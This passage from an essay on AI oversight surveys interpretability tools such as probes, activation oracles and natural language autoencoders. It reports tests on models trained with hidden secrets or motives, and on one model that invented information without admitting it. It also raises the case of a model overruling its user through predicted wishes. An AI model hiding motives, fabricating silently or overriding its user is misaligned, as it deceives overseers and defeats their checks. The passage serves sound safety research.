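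A written rule could refer to hypothetical approval directly, for example by forbidding anything the user would prohibit if asked. The model would then do the translating through its command of English, as in Christiano's most convenient black box. But the rule could refer either to what the user wants now or to conclusions he hasn't reached yet. The two can differ, as they did when Hugh thought for longer about the chimpanzee trial. Present wishes are the safer choice, because somebody can ask Hugh and compare his answer with the model's prediction. Nobody can check a prediction of what he would conclude next year, and a model could use such a prediction to overrule him today.

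Even a rule about Hugh's present wishes must specify whether it means the wishes he would have if he were informed. Developers can write that requirement in one sentence, but they would still need a way to check that the model had given the imaginary Hugh all the information that mattered.

### Turning internal states into words

To check this, they would have to find out what information the model has without relying on its output. One way is to read its activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal states. An early study of this, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023), used models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes in that study, which are simple formulas that read one property off the activations, could recover the right answer even when the model's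 output was wrong. But a probe reads only the property it was built for, and Hugh may not know in advance which properties he needs to check.

More recent tools produce ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a language model, the oracle, to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. Its roughly one million training examples include questions about the other model's instructions and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. The researchers then test the oracle on models with secrets they planted, so they know the correct answers. One model gives hints about a secret word that it has learned never to state. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading the model's internals. When the secret was a coded instruction that the model was following,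 the figures were 59% and 52%.

These are real improvements, but an overseer who relied on the oracle for the secret word would be wrong about four times in five. Vagueness is another problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

An oracle learns from questions that somebody can already answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by using two models. The verbaliser describes an activation $h$ in English, and the reconstructor tries to recover $h$ from the description alone. Both models score higher the closer the reconstruction is to $h$, so nobody has to know what the activation means. De Blanc's method for connecting two ontologies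 also used maps in both directions.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an auditor had to find their single cause. With the new tool, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had planted the motive, compared with less than 3% with other tools. Anthropic also warns that the tool's descriptions can be false. One said that a text mentioned a white jacket when it didn't. A false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than an error like this, which anyone can check against the text.

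The round trip can't rule out such mistakes. A verbaliser that swapped the words for the diamond and its glass copy could still get a perfect score, because the reconstructor can learn to swap them back, though a verbaliser that starts out speaking ordinary English is unlikely to do this. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while explaining it wrongly. In an early test by Chalnev, described in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions were enough to identify the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective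 forces a description to be faithful, although users mainly judge the tools by the reconstruction score.

### Tests where researchers knew the answer

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore tested the method on questions with known answers. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, texts whose writers' age, native language or historical period they knew. They asked it to name these attributes, first from the text and then from descriptions of its own activations while it read the text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. This suggests that the model had represented facts about the writers that it couldn't report when asked, and that the method had brought out some of them.

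Part of this gain may have another explanation. The verbaliser began its training by imitating notes that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had written after reading similar texts. It might therefore do well by simulating a capable reader, as a human simulator does, rather than by translating what Qwen represents. The later round-trip training should weaken this tendency, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

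Results on every test improved over the first 100 rounds of that training. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing when a text was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem, even though the reconstruction score kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the training may replace information useful to a reader with information more useful for reconstruction. An overseer who watched only the score would think the translation was still improving.

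They also tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that another model could confirm. Doing this briefly at the end of training made its checkable claims considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged. The checking model worked from the text and its likely continuations, and was told to give neither credit nor blame for claims about the model's inner state. The extra accuracy therefore comes from training on claims that an overseer could have checked himself, and nobody knows how far it extends to claims he couldn't check.

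Another test used tasks that Qwen couldn't complete, where it invented the missing information without admitting it. Descriptions of its activations sometimes revealed this, for instance by referring to "mock license records". The tool flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts in this way. Such a warning could help Hugh decide when to look more closely, even if he can't tell what the right information would have been. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions, then try to confirm them by other methods before trusting them.

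Questions about what a model would have done in other circumstances have been harder to answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave a predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The predictor could also use a tool for reading the model's internals, such as an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing report that several of these tools, including the autoencoder, gave no improvement over the transcript alone, perhaps because the activations contain little information about such questions. The researchers could find the right answer by changing the prompt and rerunning the model, but Hugh can't do that with a plan he can carry out only once.
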